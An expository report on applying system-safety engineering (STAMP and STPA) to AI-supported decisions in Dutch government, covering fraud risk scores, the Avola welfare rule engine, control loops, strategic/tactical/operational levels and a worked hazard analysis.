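# System safety for AI-supported decisions in government

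## AI-supported decisions in government and the idea of safety as control

AI-supported decision-making in government is the use of software to score, sort, recommend or calculate in decisions for which a person or an office remains formally responsible. Public bodies use it to award benefits, choose people for investigation, recover overpayments and sort visa applications. System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system rather than of its separate parts, and maintains it through control. Engineers developed it in the American missile and space programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, after components that worked well on their own had combined to cause losses nobody foresaw. More recently, a small number of researchers have applied it to public administration, where the loss may be a refused benefit or a false accusation of fraud. The system in this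 setting is sociotechnical, meaning that it includes the technology and the people, organisations and rules through which the technology has its effects.

Most research that directly connects system safety with AI-supported decisions in government is Dutch, and much of it comes from one group around Roel Dobbe at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). The people who recommend the method are therefore often the ones who report on its use, so any independent evidence deserves extra weight.

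### Three kinds of tool, and who decides

The Dutch national register of government algorithms gives a rough idea of scale. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports 674 entries at the end of 2024. Of these, 80 (about 12 per cent) served social welfare, including 28 for detecting fraud. The anonymised Dutch municipality that de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. These counts do not measure how many decisions the software affects, because a tool that monitors waste disposal and one that assesses welfare claims each count as one entry.

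A rule engine applies if-then rules that people wrote in advance. The municipality in that study uses one called Avola, which a contractor built to encode the written law on welfare eligibility in software. Avola uses data about an applicant, partly from government registers, to produce a recommendation on eligibility. Legal experts check the coded rules. A caseworker, the official who handles an individual citizen's case, makes the final decision.

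A risk score, by contrast, comes from a statistical or machine-learning model that learns patterns from past cases and estimates how likely a new case is to involve, say, fraud. Rotterdam used such a model to help choose which recipients of long-term social assistance to re-examine. Officials used the score to open investigations and remained responsible for what followed. In 2019 the city used the model to launch 22 per cent of its fraud investigations, although it never officially left the pilot stage. The city retired it in 2021.

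The third kind is the language-model assistant. It takes in text, such as a case file or an official's question, and produces text, such as a summary, a draft letter or a suggested answer. The official who signs the letter makes the decision. Nobody lists in advance everything the assistant may produce, which makes it harder to state what it must never do.

People can be formally responsible for decisions while being involved in them to very different degrees. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, adopts a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the machine offers options and a person chooses. At the second, it acts once a person approves, and at the third, it acts unless a person vetoes. At the fourth, it acts and then informs someone, and at the fifth, it acts alone. Avola is at or near the lowest level, but even there, some of the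 deciding happens before the caseworker opens the file. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa triage system, describes how algorithms tend to move discretion into data pipelines, classification schemes and office routines instead of removing it.

### Loss, hazard and safety constraint

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders in the system find unacceptable. For a benefits office, one obvious loss is refusing a benefit to a household entitled to it. The TU Delft thesis *Citizen safety in governmental AI-supported decision-making* also counts the opposite error, clearing criminals who take public money, as unacceptable. Any list of losses therefore involves a political choice, and reducing one of these errors in a fraud-detection system tends to increase the other.

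A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. Suppose the office decides claims using outdated income records. An applicant who has savings and understands the rules well may spot the mistake and have it corrected, but one who has no savings and cannot follow the letter may lose the rent money. The definition separates the state of the system from the conditions around it to direct designers to what they can change. In this case, the office controls the state of its records but has little control over the applicant's savings.

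A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of a hazardous state. For example, a constraint might be that the office must not refuse a claim based on income data more than three months old without first checking the data with the applicant. The same constraint can apply to software, a work instruction and a manager's staffing plan.

### Reliable software, unsafe decisions

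*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the standard account of modern system safety, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson's best-known example of the difference is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software, following its specification, treated these signals as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

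A decision system can cause harm even when its software meets its specification. Suppose a statute orders a household to repay a full year of benefit if it reports a rise in income more than 30 days late. A rule engine applies this to ten thousand households without error, and a family that posted the form on day 31 owes several thousand euros. More testing would only confirm that the software works. If the statute instead said working days and the specification said calendar days, the program would still meet its specification, but every household that reported more than 30 calendar days late and no more than 30 working days late would receive an unlawful bill.

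Correct rules can also do harm when they are applied to outdated facts. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, based on a concern raised by ombudsman staff, in which Avola runs on out-of-date register data. The caseworker trusts the tool because it merely "implements the law", misses the error, and refuses a benefit to someone entitled to it. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) report a real case of this type in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, for which they interviewed twelve Dutch public professionals. Interviewees recalled a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. When all the agencies met, they discovered that the agency receiving the data interpreted them differently from the agency that had issued them.

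A system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. If a benefits office's software crashes every week but payments continue at the old rate until it recovers, the crashes are a nuisance, but nobody goes without money.

### What system safety changes

Component-based safety engineering examines how each part of a system can fail, how often, and what backup would help. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as inadequate control. Components may still break, but the analyst asks which safety constraint the system violated and why nothing enforced it. The cause may lie anywhere in the safety control structure, which links controllers from parliament down to caseworkers and software through instructions going down and feedback going up. Analysts use a companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for gaps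 in control before harm occurs.

Leveson also set out seven assumptions to replace those of older safety practice, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) turns them into seven lessons for AI. Two of the lessons distinguish reliability from safety, one for components in general and one for software. Dobbe borrows Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to describe how designers, because code has no physical limits, keep adding to it until people can no longer understand the whole. Outsourcing makes this worse by distancing programmers from the people who know the work. Leveson concluded that nearly all serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years resulted from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She was writing about engineered systems, so the proportion may not hold for welfare software.

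Another lesson is to stop searching for a root cause. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its car-deck doors open. Normally a crew member closed them and the first officer stayed to check. That day the first officer had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The ship was also on an unfamiliar route, where the crew had to lower the bow with ballast so the loading ramp could reach the deck. If an inquiry stops at the crew member, the problems with the schedule and the ramp remain. Leveson prefers to rank remedies by how much future loss they would prevent, regardless of which cause they address.

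An operator's error is largely a product of the working environment. Dobbe's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American investigators named the distracted test driver as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Dobbe takes from Leveson the principles that designers should give operators more than one path to a safe state, let them act in steps, and make errors visible while they are still reversible. In a benefits office, that could mean giving a second official the power to halt the recovery of overpaid benefits, reducing a payment before stopping it, and sending a warning letter before making the decision.

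Leveson doubts probabilistic risk figures, but more cautiously than her followers sometimes suggest. She writes that risk "may be" better understood in other ways. The objection is that such calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify, such as pressure from management. Dobbe adds that training a machine learning model makes wrong outputs less likely but does not rule any out. An error rate of 1 per cent over 50,000 decisions a year means 500 wrong decisions, and the rate does not show whether anyone can find and repair them. But without the rate, an office would not know that there were 500 to look for, so this seems a reason to supplement the figures rather than drop them.

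Systems also change. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences erode in a predictable way, especially under pressure to cut costs. There are signs of this in the Dutch interviews. One professional asked, "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" Another expected organisations to replace experienced staff with cheaper people who only check the machine, after which nobody could do the task by hand. Yet Delfos and colleagues found that their interviewees did not describe the general tendency to drift towards higher risk. Audits, incident investigations and reporting channels are the usual ways to catch this drift.

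The last lesson, that blame is the enemy of safety, is the hardest to apply in government. Leveson argues that blame is a legal or moral concept with no place in engineering, and that it makes people hide what went wrong. One Dutch interviewee described an organisation where the political reaction to a single mistake still hampered openness four years later. But courts and parliaments exist partly to establish who is responsible, and a citizen who has lost a home may reasonably want to know. Delfos and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between accountability and safety.

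### The control loop

Control in this tradition means keeping a process within limits by acting on it and watching the result. A controller is a person, organisation or program that does this. The loop runs as follows, for a thermostat and for a caseworker:

1. The controller compares its picture of the process with its goal. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with the set temperature; the caseworker compares a household's recorded circumstances with the legal conditions.
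2. The controller acts: it switches on the heating, or pays, refuses or asks for more papers.
3. The process responds, while outside disturbances also push on it. Someone opens a window; a parent loses a job.
4. Feedback comes back, as a temperature reading or as a bank statement, a complaint or a court ruling.
5. The controller updates its picture of the process, called the process model, and begins again.

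Every link in the control loop takes time. A refusal can stop a household's income at once, while news of a successful appeal may take months to reach the office and may never reach the caseworker who refused. Feedback can also measure the wrong thing. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a signal indicated that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired the signal to the valve's power supply rather than its position. An agency makes the same mistake when it records that a letter was sent and takes this to mean that the citizen was informed.

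If the process model no longer matches the process, the controller takes a harmful action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops an action too soon or continues it too long. Leveson therefore takes four conditions for effective control from control theory. The controller must have a clear goal that includes the safety constraints (the goal condition), be able to affect the state of the process (the action condition), have an adequate model of the process (the model condition), and be able to find out what state the process is in (the observability condition). Dobbe adds that a human controller who works with AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

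### The caseworker and the citizen as controllers

A caseworker who sees a high fraud-risk score beside a recipient's name may have only a partly clear goal. If the office tracks money recovered, the caseworker knows what to pursue but has no stated limit on wrongful accusations. Explicit safety goals and constraints also did not come up in the interviews by Delfos and colleagues.

Caseworkers formally have the power to act, because they may set the score aside. In practice, one interviewee suggested, this power depends on a culture in which civil servants can criticise the systems and procedures they work with. The caseworker's process model is weaker still. Several interviewees said that the civil servants who use model outputs know too little about how the models work to check them properly. In Rotterdam, the training data came from experts' earlier choices of whom to investigate and probably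 over-represented some groups. A high score could therefore partly reflect whom officials used to inspect, and a caseworker unaware of this would misread it. Observability is also limited, because the caseworker sees a score and a file, perhaps without the reasons for the score, and learns little about the people the model did not flag. Under these conditions, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is close to what one should expect.

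A caseworker who met all four conditions for one benefit could still do harm, because other agencies act on the same household. The TU Delft thesis *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (2022) traced unforeseen effects of automated Dutch benefit laws mainly to laws being "organized per organization", with no controller above them to prevent overlap. The lack of an accurate model of the citizen also contributed. Dobbe sees a similar gap in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the system had no representation of how being falsely classified as a fraudster would affect a family.

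Some officials also describe citizens as controllers. The Dutch interior ministry lists "increasing the controllability of the government" among the aims of its algorithm register, reasoning that people can better control a government that shows what it does. The Dutch verb *controleren* usually means to check, so the English translation may suggest more control than the ministry intended. The study by de Troya and colleagues allows a rough test of the idea, but it had only eight participants. All came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office or civil society organisations, and none was recruited as someone subject to Avola's recommendations.

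The citizen has a clear goal, the right decision in one case, but others set the safety constraints. Citizens can act through complaints, the ombudsman, the courts and freedom-of-information requests. However, the municipality passes a complaint back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and civil society participants thought information requests were too high a barrier for most citizens. The register offers little from which to build a process model, since participants could not tell from it what type of algorithm Avola was or which features it used. It also gives citizens little to observe, because the entry recorded that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights but gave none of the findings. One ombudsman researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

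Individual citizens are poor controllers by these conditions, but they could be a good source of feedback if someone collected their complaints and looked for patterns in them. Ombudsmen and civil society organisations come closer to meeting the conditions, although in this study they too lacked the documents they would need.

### How far work on the model can go

If safety depends on the whole loop, research that concentrates on the AI model covers only part of it. Dobbe (2025) makes this case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them. The experts defined a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out users, work instructions and organisations. They defined safety as avoiding harmful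 outputs. Dobbe argues that both definitions reduce safety to the reliability of a model.

A reliable model is not enough to make a system safe, and it is not always necessary. Facial recognition becomes more dangerous as its accuracy improves if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that engineers must set safety goals for the system in its setting and derive the model's requirements from them. Techniques that adjust a finished model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on people's ratings of its answers), may make it more reliable but cannot by themselves support a claim that it is safe. Because the developers of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which it will be used, Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose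 AI" an oxymoron and recommends simpler, narrower tools for many critical tasks.

The Rotterdam case gives this some support. Buszydlik and colleagues identified five types of hazard associated with the city's risk score and asked how far explanations of the model's outputs could have addressed each one. Several major hazards would have remained even if people had been able to understand the model's logic. The analysis relies on documents about a retired system, so it is stronger evidence of what could have gone wrong than of what did.

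There is still a good case for model-level work, and Dobbe partly grants it by saying that various risks may benefit from changes to the model, filter or interface. Leveson's own method turns system-level limits into requirements for components. A limit on the temperature of a chemical reactor, for example, becomes a rule about when a particular valve must be open, and somebody has to build software that follows it. The Rotterdam model itself performed poorly and flagged people from vulnerable groups more often than expected. The journalists who revealed this had the model file, its code and its training data. A study of office procedures alone could easily have missed these faults.

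A municipality that buys a language-model assistant can write procedures for using it but usually cannot retrain it, so the developer should fix faults that recur at every customer. Some of the dangers in the International AI Safety Report, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, come from users who belong to no organisation that would restrain them. For such users, the limits built into the model are among the few controls left.

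Dobbe's narrower claim, that a model's test results cannot show that a benefits process is safe, is convincing for public decisions. The claim that general-purpose AI is in some ways fundamentally unsafe is less convincing because it rests on the history of complex software, not on evidence from assistants used in public offices. Much would depend on how tightly an office can constrain what its assistant does.

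## The strategic, tactical and operational levels and the three contexts

The safety control structure of a benefits system can contain a dozen controllers, from parliament down to the program that issues payments. Officials and management researchers often sort them into three levels. At the strategic level, parliament, ministers and local councils set law, policy goals, budgets and mandates. At the tactical level, an organisation turns policy into systems, procedures, staffing and monitoring. At the operational level, caseworkers and software decide individual cases. Sorting by level shows who could intervene, but an intervention also has to work in its context, which may be political, organisational or technological.

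### Where the three levels come from

The scheme comes mainly from American management theory of the 1960s. In *Framework for Analysis*, Anthony (1964) described three processes. Strategic planning sets the guidelines for management control, which in turn sets the guidelines for technical control. In Martin's summary, strategic planning includes deciding on changes to an organisation's objectives and to the resources for reaching them. Management control means ensuring that the organisation obtains resources and uses them effectively and efficiently. Anthony accepted that the processes have no sharp boundaries, but warned that people who design control systems will make expensive errors if they ignore the differences.

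Anthony did not call any of his three processes "tactical". The university course page *Mangement Decision Levels* traces the division into strategy, tactics and operations to his work of 1965, and adds that the terms are largely military. Armed forces put them in a different order. In NATO doctrine, strategy covers the aims of a war, the operational level covers the campaigns to achieve them, and the tactical level covers the battles. In management, "tactical" is the middle level and "operational" the lowest. A former army officer and a benefits manager could therefore agree that a problem is "operational" while the officer is thinking of a regional plan and the manager of a single claim. From here on, this report uses the management order.

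Anthony's scheme needs some adjustment before it can be used for safety. Takaichi, who traces about forty years of revisions to Anthony's textbook, reports that the 1965 version took strategy as given and limited management control to carrying it out. The 2001 edition extended management control into lower management and renamed the lowest process "task control". A safety control structure cannot take strategy as given. If caseworkers find that a rule ruins households that did nothing wrong, somebody above them has to be able to learn this and change the rule.

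The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Methods of Safety Decision Making* (2011) summarises 1994 work by Andrew Hale and colleagues, who separated three levels of safety management by the kind of correction people make. At the level of execution, people correct departures from an agreed procedure. At the level of planning, they rewrite the procedure when it no longer seems right. At the level of structure and management, they reconsider the whole arrangement when planning keeps failing. Hale and colleagues warned against equating these levels with the shop floor, first-line managers and senior managers. For example, a caseworker who notices the same faulty data field in three files and drafts a new checking procedure is working at the planning, or tactical, level.

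### From six layers to three

Safety researchers usually work with more than three levels. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, divided the control of an industrial hazard into six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down through these levels, while work logs, operations reviews, incident reports and public opinion pass up.

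The hierarchy in *Engineering a Safer World* is similar. Legislatures are at the top. Regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations share the next level, followed by company management, operations management, human controllers and automated controllers, which act on the physical process. Each level limits what the one below may do. Control can break down at any level because nobody is responsible for a constraint, the instructions are unsafe, the people below do not carry them out, or feedback is missing or misread.

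The following table shows one way to fold these hierarchies into three levels.

| Level | Anthony | Rasmussen | *Engineering a Safer World* | A benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Strategic planning | Government; regulators and associations | Legislatures; regulators, courts, insurers, unions | Parliament, ministry, supervisors, courts |
| Tactical | Management control | Company; management | Company management; operations management | Agency board, managers, system owners |
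| Operational | Technical control | Staff; work | Human controllers; automated controllers | Caseworkers, decision software |

A three-level chart puts a supervisor in the same box as the ministry whose policies it may have to criticise. This can hide failures between organisations. In Rasmussen's map of the conflicts behind tanker and ferry accidents, for example, shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, and neither group informed legislators adequately. A three-level chart would label both the classification societies and the legislators "strategic", so it would not show the poor communication between them.

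Local government is also hard to assign to one level. Rasmussen mapped another accident, in which a truck carrying dangerous goods ended up in a ditch and its ruptured tank spilled oil into a drinking water supply. That map has a separate layer for local planning and budgeting because road maintenance was a factor in the accident. Similarly, a municipality that carries out national welfare law works at the tactical level from the ministry's perspective, but its council also sets its own policy and budgets. The levels depend on which system is under study, so an analyst has to specify the system first.

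The three levels leave out the supplier if the chart covers only the agency. *Engineering a Safer World* draws two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. A manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about the conditions of use, and customers have to report how the system performs. The contractor that builds a rule engine has its own managers and deadlines, and an agency that changes its intake form may invalidate an assumption nobody told it about.

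The operational level puts caseworkers and software in the same box, which hides the interaction between them where automation bias arises. For all these reasons, the three levels are more useful for sorting interventions than for finding hazards. Leveson does allow analysts to focus on part of a control structure, provided they first identify the hazards of the whole system and work down from them.

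Rasmussen also complained that researchers study each level in isolation. Political scientists and lawyers study the top, management scholars the middle and engineers the bottom, and theories of management end up treating hospitals and banks alike. After a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official suggested on television that safety might decline because banks and investors increasingly ran the ships. Rasmussen wanted studies that follow one type of hazard through every level.

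### Political, organisational and technological contexts

*Citizen safety in governmental AI-supported decision-making*, the TU Delft thesis, addresses part of that task for public administration. It examines how government can safeguard citizens in AI-supported decisions, starting from a case in which the Dutch government wrongly accused 20,000 parents of fraud. It uses design science, in which a researcher develops a solution to a practical problem and tests it. The work has three cycles: the relevance cycle brings in knowledge from practice, the rigour cycle adds existing research, and the design cycle combines them into something new.

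The thesis first establishes what belongs to the decision system, then defines citizen safety in relation to that system, and finally combines the two. It covers strategic, tactical and operational challenges and adds the political dimension, arguing that researchers have barely studied such systems as wholes. It validates the result with a serious game, meaning one designed for learning or testing rather than entertainment. Such a game can reveal whether players understand a design and where their roles conflict, but it cannot show that fewer citizens would wrongly lose a benefit, since no citizen's income depends on the outcome.

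Politics can be treated as more than the top level, as one of three contexts that are separate from the levels. The political context includes majorities, press attention and public arguments about what a benefit is for. The organisational context includes workloads, routines, incentives and culture. The technological context includes data, software and the links between registers. Delfos and colleagues use a simpler division between technical factors and institutional ones, such as rules, norms and organisational culture. Splitting the institutional factors into political and organisational ones is useful because different people can change them. For example, a manager can reduce a caseload but cannot control how parliament reacts to news of a fraud ring.

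*AI Governance in the City of Amsterdam* (Brom, 2021) uses four nested layers. It is a TU Delft master's thesis, with Dobbe as daily supervisor and an internship at the city, so it is not independent evidence. The innermost layer is the AI model, with weaknesses such as overfitting, where a model learns its training cases too closely and does badly on new ones. The next layers out are the department that deploys the model, the political and administrative layer that sets policy objectives, and society, including the citizens the system affects. The thesis also separates vulnerabilities that emerge before a system goes into use from those that emerge afterwards.

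To test the model, Brom interviewed people involved in three Amsterdam systems, which handled reports of problems in public space, the risk of illegal holiday rentals, and parking control by scanning cars. The interviews identified 52 vulnerabilities, and 46 of them fitted the model. The other six led Brom to add three categories: adopting a model without enough capacity to control it, inadequate security, and strategic behaviour by people dealing with the model. Brom considered this share of misfits acceptably low. The test was lenient, though, because almost any complaint can fit a broad category, and Brom both built the model and sorted the answers. The result is some evidence that the list of vulnerabilities is fairly complete, but weaker evidence that four is the right number of layers.

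The three inner layers correspond roughly to the technological, organisational and political contexts, but the societal layer has no counterpart. An analysis based on the three contexts can therefore miss how citizens' behaviour contributes to harm. For example, Amsterdam's system for reporting problems in public space tended to favour residents who were more outspoken or trusted the government more. This was partly due to how residents behaved, and an engineer could have made the model more accurate without noticing that cause. The people involved did not recognise that the influence of these reports on street upkeep had become a political choice. Anyone using the three contexts should list citizens' behaviour separately as a possible cause of harm.

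Brom also found that solving a problem in one layer often created difficulties in another. For example, inviting residents to contribute ideas makes a system more open but can bias it towards those who take part. Giving developers time and freedom may produce a technically better model that staff cannot use or explain. These observations come from one city and do not show how often such conflicts occur.

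### Why level and context are separate

Levels and contexts are easy to confuse because politicians mostly work at the top and software mostly runs at the bottom. Rasmussen's drawing adds to the confusion by showing the changing political climate acting on the upper levels and fast technological change acting on the lowest. But a given level does not always go with the same context, so the two need separate lists.

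The levels and the contexts often do not match. Parking control in Amsterdam depended on scan cars, yet one of the main concerns was the contract between the city and its contractor, Egis Parking Services. Interviewees questioned whether the performance targets in that contract led to fair routes for the cars. Managers negotiate such targets at the tactical level, but the targets take effect through a technology. Technology can also constrain the strategic level. Suppose parliament votes to let officials reduce a benefit by a tenth while they investigate, but the payment system can only pay in full or stop. Politics also affects individual cases. A caseworker who opens a doubtful file the week after a newspaper exposes a fraud ring may judge it more harshly than they would have a month earlier.

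The table below gives one possible intervention for each combination. The examples are illustrative and come from no study.

| Level | Political context | Organisational context | Technological context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Human: parliament debates how many wrongful stops it will accept in order to catch more fraud. | Human: the ministry funds enough staff to hear every citizen whose benefit is at risk. | Human: the ministry refuses to pay for software that auditors may not inspect. |
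| Tactical | Human: the agency's director publishes wrongful stops next to money recovered. | Machine: scheduling software gives no new files to a caseworker with overdue hearings. | Machine: a monitor alerts managers when the software suddenly proposes many more stops. |
| Operational | Human: a caseworker records a politician's request about a named family and passes the file to a colleague. | Human: a caseworker asks a second official to review a doubtful file. | Machine: payment software rejects a stop order if the file contains no record of a hearing. |

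Whether a person or a machine intervenes is a further, separate question. A ministry official can act on the technological context by refusing a purchase, and scheduling software can act on the organisational context by limiting a workload. The cells also depend on one another. An alert about a sudden rise in proposed stops is of little use if the supplier's contract prevents managers from learning why the software changed, and a second official can review a doubtful file only if the budget covers two officials.

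### Following one constraint through the levels

One safety constraint is that the agency must not stop a benefit until an official who can see the file has heard the citizen. It addresses the hazard that the agency is about to cut off a household's income based on facts the household has had no chance to correct.

*Engineering a Safer World* shows how to divide up such a constraint, using the drinking water system in Ontario, Canada. The hazard is public exposure to contaminants. One constraint is that water quality must not be compromised, and a second is that if it is, public health measures must reduce exposure. The provincial government has to set up regulators, give them resources and check their work, while the local utility has to add chlorine and measure what remains in the water. Benefits need a similar second constraint. If the agency wrongly stops a payment, it must restore it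 before the household misses the rent.

At the strategic level, Parliament has to write the hearing requirement in terms that an agency can apply. The law should specify whether cutting a benefit by 80 per cent counts as stopping it, whether an unanswered letter counts as a hearing, and which exceptions apply, such as the death of the recipient. Parliament also has to fund the work. If the agency proposes 12,000 stops a year and each hearing takes an hour including the paperwork, that is 12,000 hours, or almost nine full-time officials at 1,400 working hours each. If the law requires the hearings without funding those officials, the agency will have to either break the law or exceed its budget.

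Somebody must also decide who bears the cost of waiting for a hearing, since caseworkers cannot settle that one file at a time. Someone who is no longer entitled to €1,200 a month but keeps receiving it during a two-month wait is overpaid by €2,400. If the agency later reclaims it all, the rule meant to protect people has left that person in debt.

At the tactical level, managers have to build the procedure, the training and the software. The words "who can see the file" rule out a call centre whose staff can read only a summary screen. Managers must also decide who checks that hearings take place. Leveson describes a Titan/Centaur launch that lost its satellite after a typing error on a tape of flight data. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each group thought another was doing so. An agency's legal and IT departments could make the same mistake about hearings.

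Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to every controller in an organisation. For a caseworker, responsibility would mean the duty to hear the citizen, authority the power to keep the payment going, and accountability a record that somebody else examines. If managers assign the duty without the power, the caseworker can hear the citizen but cannot keep the payment going.

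Software can enforce part of the constraint by preventing a payment from being stopped when the file contains no hearing record. Engineers have long designed equipment to fail into a safe state. Old railway signals had weights that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. In a benefits office, the safe state is usually to continue payments instead when information is missing. But the software can establish only that a record exists, and a hurried caseworker can create one in seconds.

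At the operational level, the caseworker contacts the citizen, explains which facts led to the proposed stop, listens, checks any correction against the file and then decides. No script will cover every conversation. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following them exactly. Some departures from the script will help citizens, such as ringing in the evening when a parent is home from work, but others will reduce the hearing to a formality. Managers need to be able to tell the difference.

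Information about daily operations must reach the levels above. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," Rasmussen wrote. Ontario's utilities measure the chlorine left in the water, which is quick, and test samples in a laboratory, which is slower but more accurate. A benefits agency could similarly count the recorded hearings every day and have managers listen to a sample of recordings every month. It should also count how often a hearing changes the decision. If 500 hearings in a row change nothing, either the files are remarkably good or the hearings have become a formality, and managers can only tell which by listening to the recordings.

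Each level needs different information. Leveson notes that the manager of an oil refinery needs to know the state of its safety equipment and staff training, while the head of the parent company needs less detail about each refinery and a broader view of them all. Caseworkers should tell managers which register supplied the wrong fact and which citizens they could not reach. Parliament needs the number of stops, the share that hearings reversed, the average wait and the cost, but not individual files. It also needs to know which groups rarely attend hearings, because a national average can hide them.

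**The levels react at different speeds.** A caseworker can postpone a stop in minutes. Managers might change a work instruction in weeks, but new software or extra staff will probably take months. Legislation is slower still. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. A minister can order an agency to suspend all stops within a day, so agreeing on a better rule usually takes longest.

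A common remedy is to delegate to people who receive information sooner. The "general duty clause" in American workplace law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets them decide how. Rasmussen reports that the clause considerably strengthened regulators' ability to protect workers. Parliament could likewise require a fair hearing and let agencies decide how to provide one.

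Delegation works only if somebody checks how the lower level uses its freedom. These checks were weak in the case of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, according to Leveson's analysis. Partly because resources were limited, Dutch regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings. Annual inspections confirmed that the right written procedures existed and included a few spot checks. Yet operators without the necessary experience had written the instructions for restarting the reactor, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. A catalyst's composition had also changed over the years without new tests. The reactor exploded even though the safety devices worked as designed. Leveson had to infer some of management's reasons from the official accident report, but the gap between paperwork and practice is clear. A supervisor who asks a benefits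 agency only for its hearing procedure could miss a similar gap.

It therefore makes sense to delegate some powers but not others. Caseworkers and managers should be able to delay a stop on their own authority, because they see problems first and a delay is easier to undo than an eviction. The power to permit skipping a hearing should stay with parliament, where the decision is public.

Managers can sometimes act before any feedback arrives. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones unless the pilots switched to a compatible mode. The pilots had instructions to switch for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawk. Leveson uses the case to show the danger of changing parts of a control structure at different speeds,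 and points out that a temporary instruction could have made up for the mismatch. If a tax office changes how it reports income, a benefits agency can likewise order that no benefits be stopped on the basis of the new data until someone has checked a sample by hand. It could issue that order on the day the data change, months before the first successful appeal.

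## How a hazard analysis is done, worked through on a welfare eligibility tool

STPA applies the idea of safety as control in four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the safety control structure. Third, they look for commands that could be dangerous in some situation, and fourth, they work out why anyone would give such a command. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard manual, uses the wheel brakes of an airliner as its running example. De Troya and colleagues applied all four steps to Avola, the rule engine that advises caseworkers in a Dutch municipality on whether an applicant is eligible for welfare.

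The researchers describe failures that could happen. They did not document any household that lost a benefit because of Avola, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the municipality's own assessment of the tool.

Eight people took part: four municipal officials, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organisations. The officials gave interviews about Avola and the municipality's algorithm register, while the other four attended a workshop on what they expected from such a register. Two three-hour mapping workshops followed, one for two of the officials and one for the four outsiders. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, participants received a draft map of Avola on a large sheet of paper. They spent 40 minutes correcting and extending it alone, guided by 11 questions, and another 40 minutes comparing their maps. The researchers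 then merged the six maps into one.

Because STPA is complex, participants worked only on the control structure, and the researchers did the other steps. Engineers normally carry out STPA with the people who design and operate the system. No participant was a caseworker or worked for Bizzomate, the contractor that supplies Avola. The municipality's product owner for Avola gave an interview but did not draw a map. The analysis's assumptions about caseworkers therefore come mostly from people who oversee or criticise their work, and a caseworker might have corrected some of them.

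### Step 1: losses and hazards

Analysts begin by listing the stakeholders and what each values. From this list they derive the losses, the hazards that can cause them, and a safety constraint for each hazard. They link every hazard to its losses so that someone reading a detailed requirement years later can trace it to the harm it should prevent.

Most of the difficulty in identifying hazards is in wording them. Leveson and Thomas reject "brake failure" because it names a part, whereas the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, whatever the reason. They also reject "aircraft in flight", because an airline cannot operate without it. They advise against the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem, and against lists of more than about seven to ten hazards. By these rules, "the municipality decides a claim on facts that do not match the household's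 circumstances" is a hazard, while simply deciding a claim is not.

The published part of the Avola analysis lists three losses: the denial of benefits eligibility, a deterioration of the system's performance, and the inability to contest a decision. It does not list payments to people who are not entitled to them, which a municipal treasurer would probably add. Analysts search only for hazards and actions that lead to a listed loss, so omitting one affects the rest of the analysis.

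The hazards in the study, which include "opaque decision logic" and a failure to identify errors, fit the manual's rules less well. Opacity is a property of one component, and a household can receive the right benefit from a tool nobody understands. Leveson and Thomas would treat opacity as a cause and examine it in step 4. An analyst who starts from opacity will look for ways to explain Avola's output, while one who starts from decisions based on wrong facts will also look at outdated government registers, which can cause wrong decisions even when the tool is transparent. De Troya and colleagues did include outdated data, but they did so because an ombudsman researcher raised it in the workshop.

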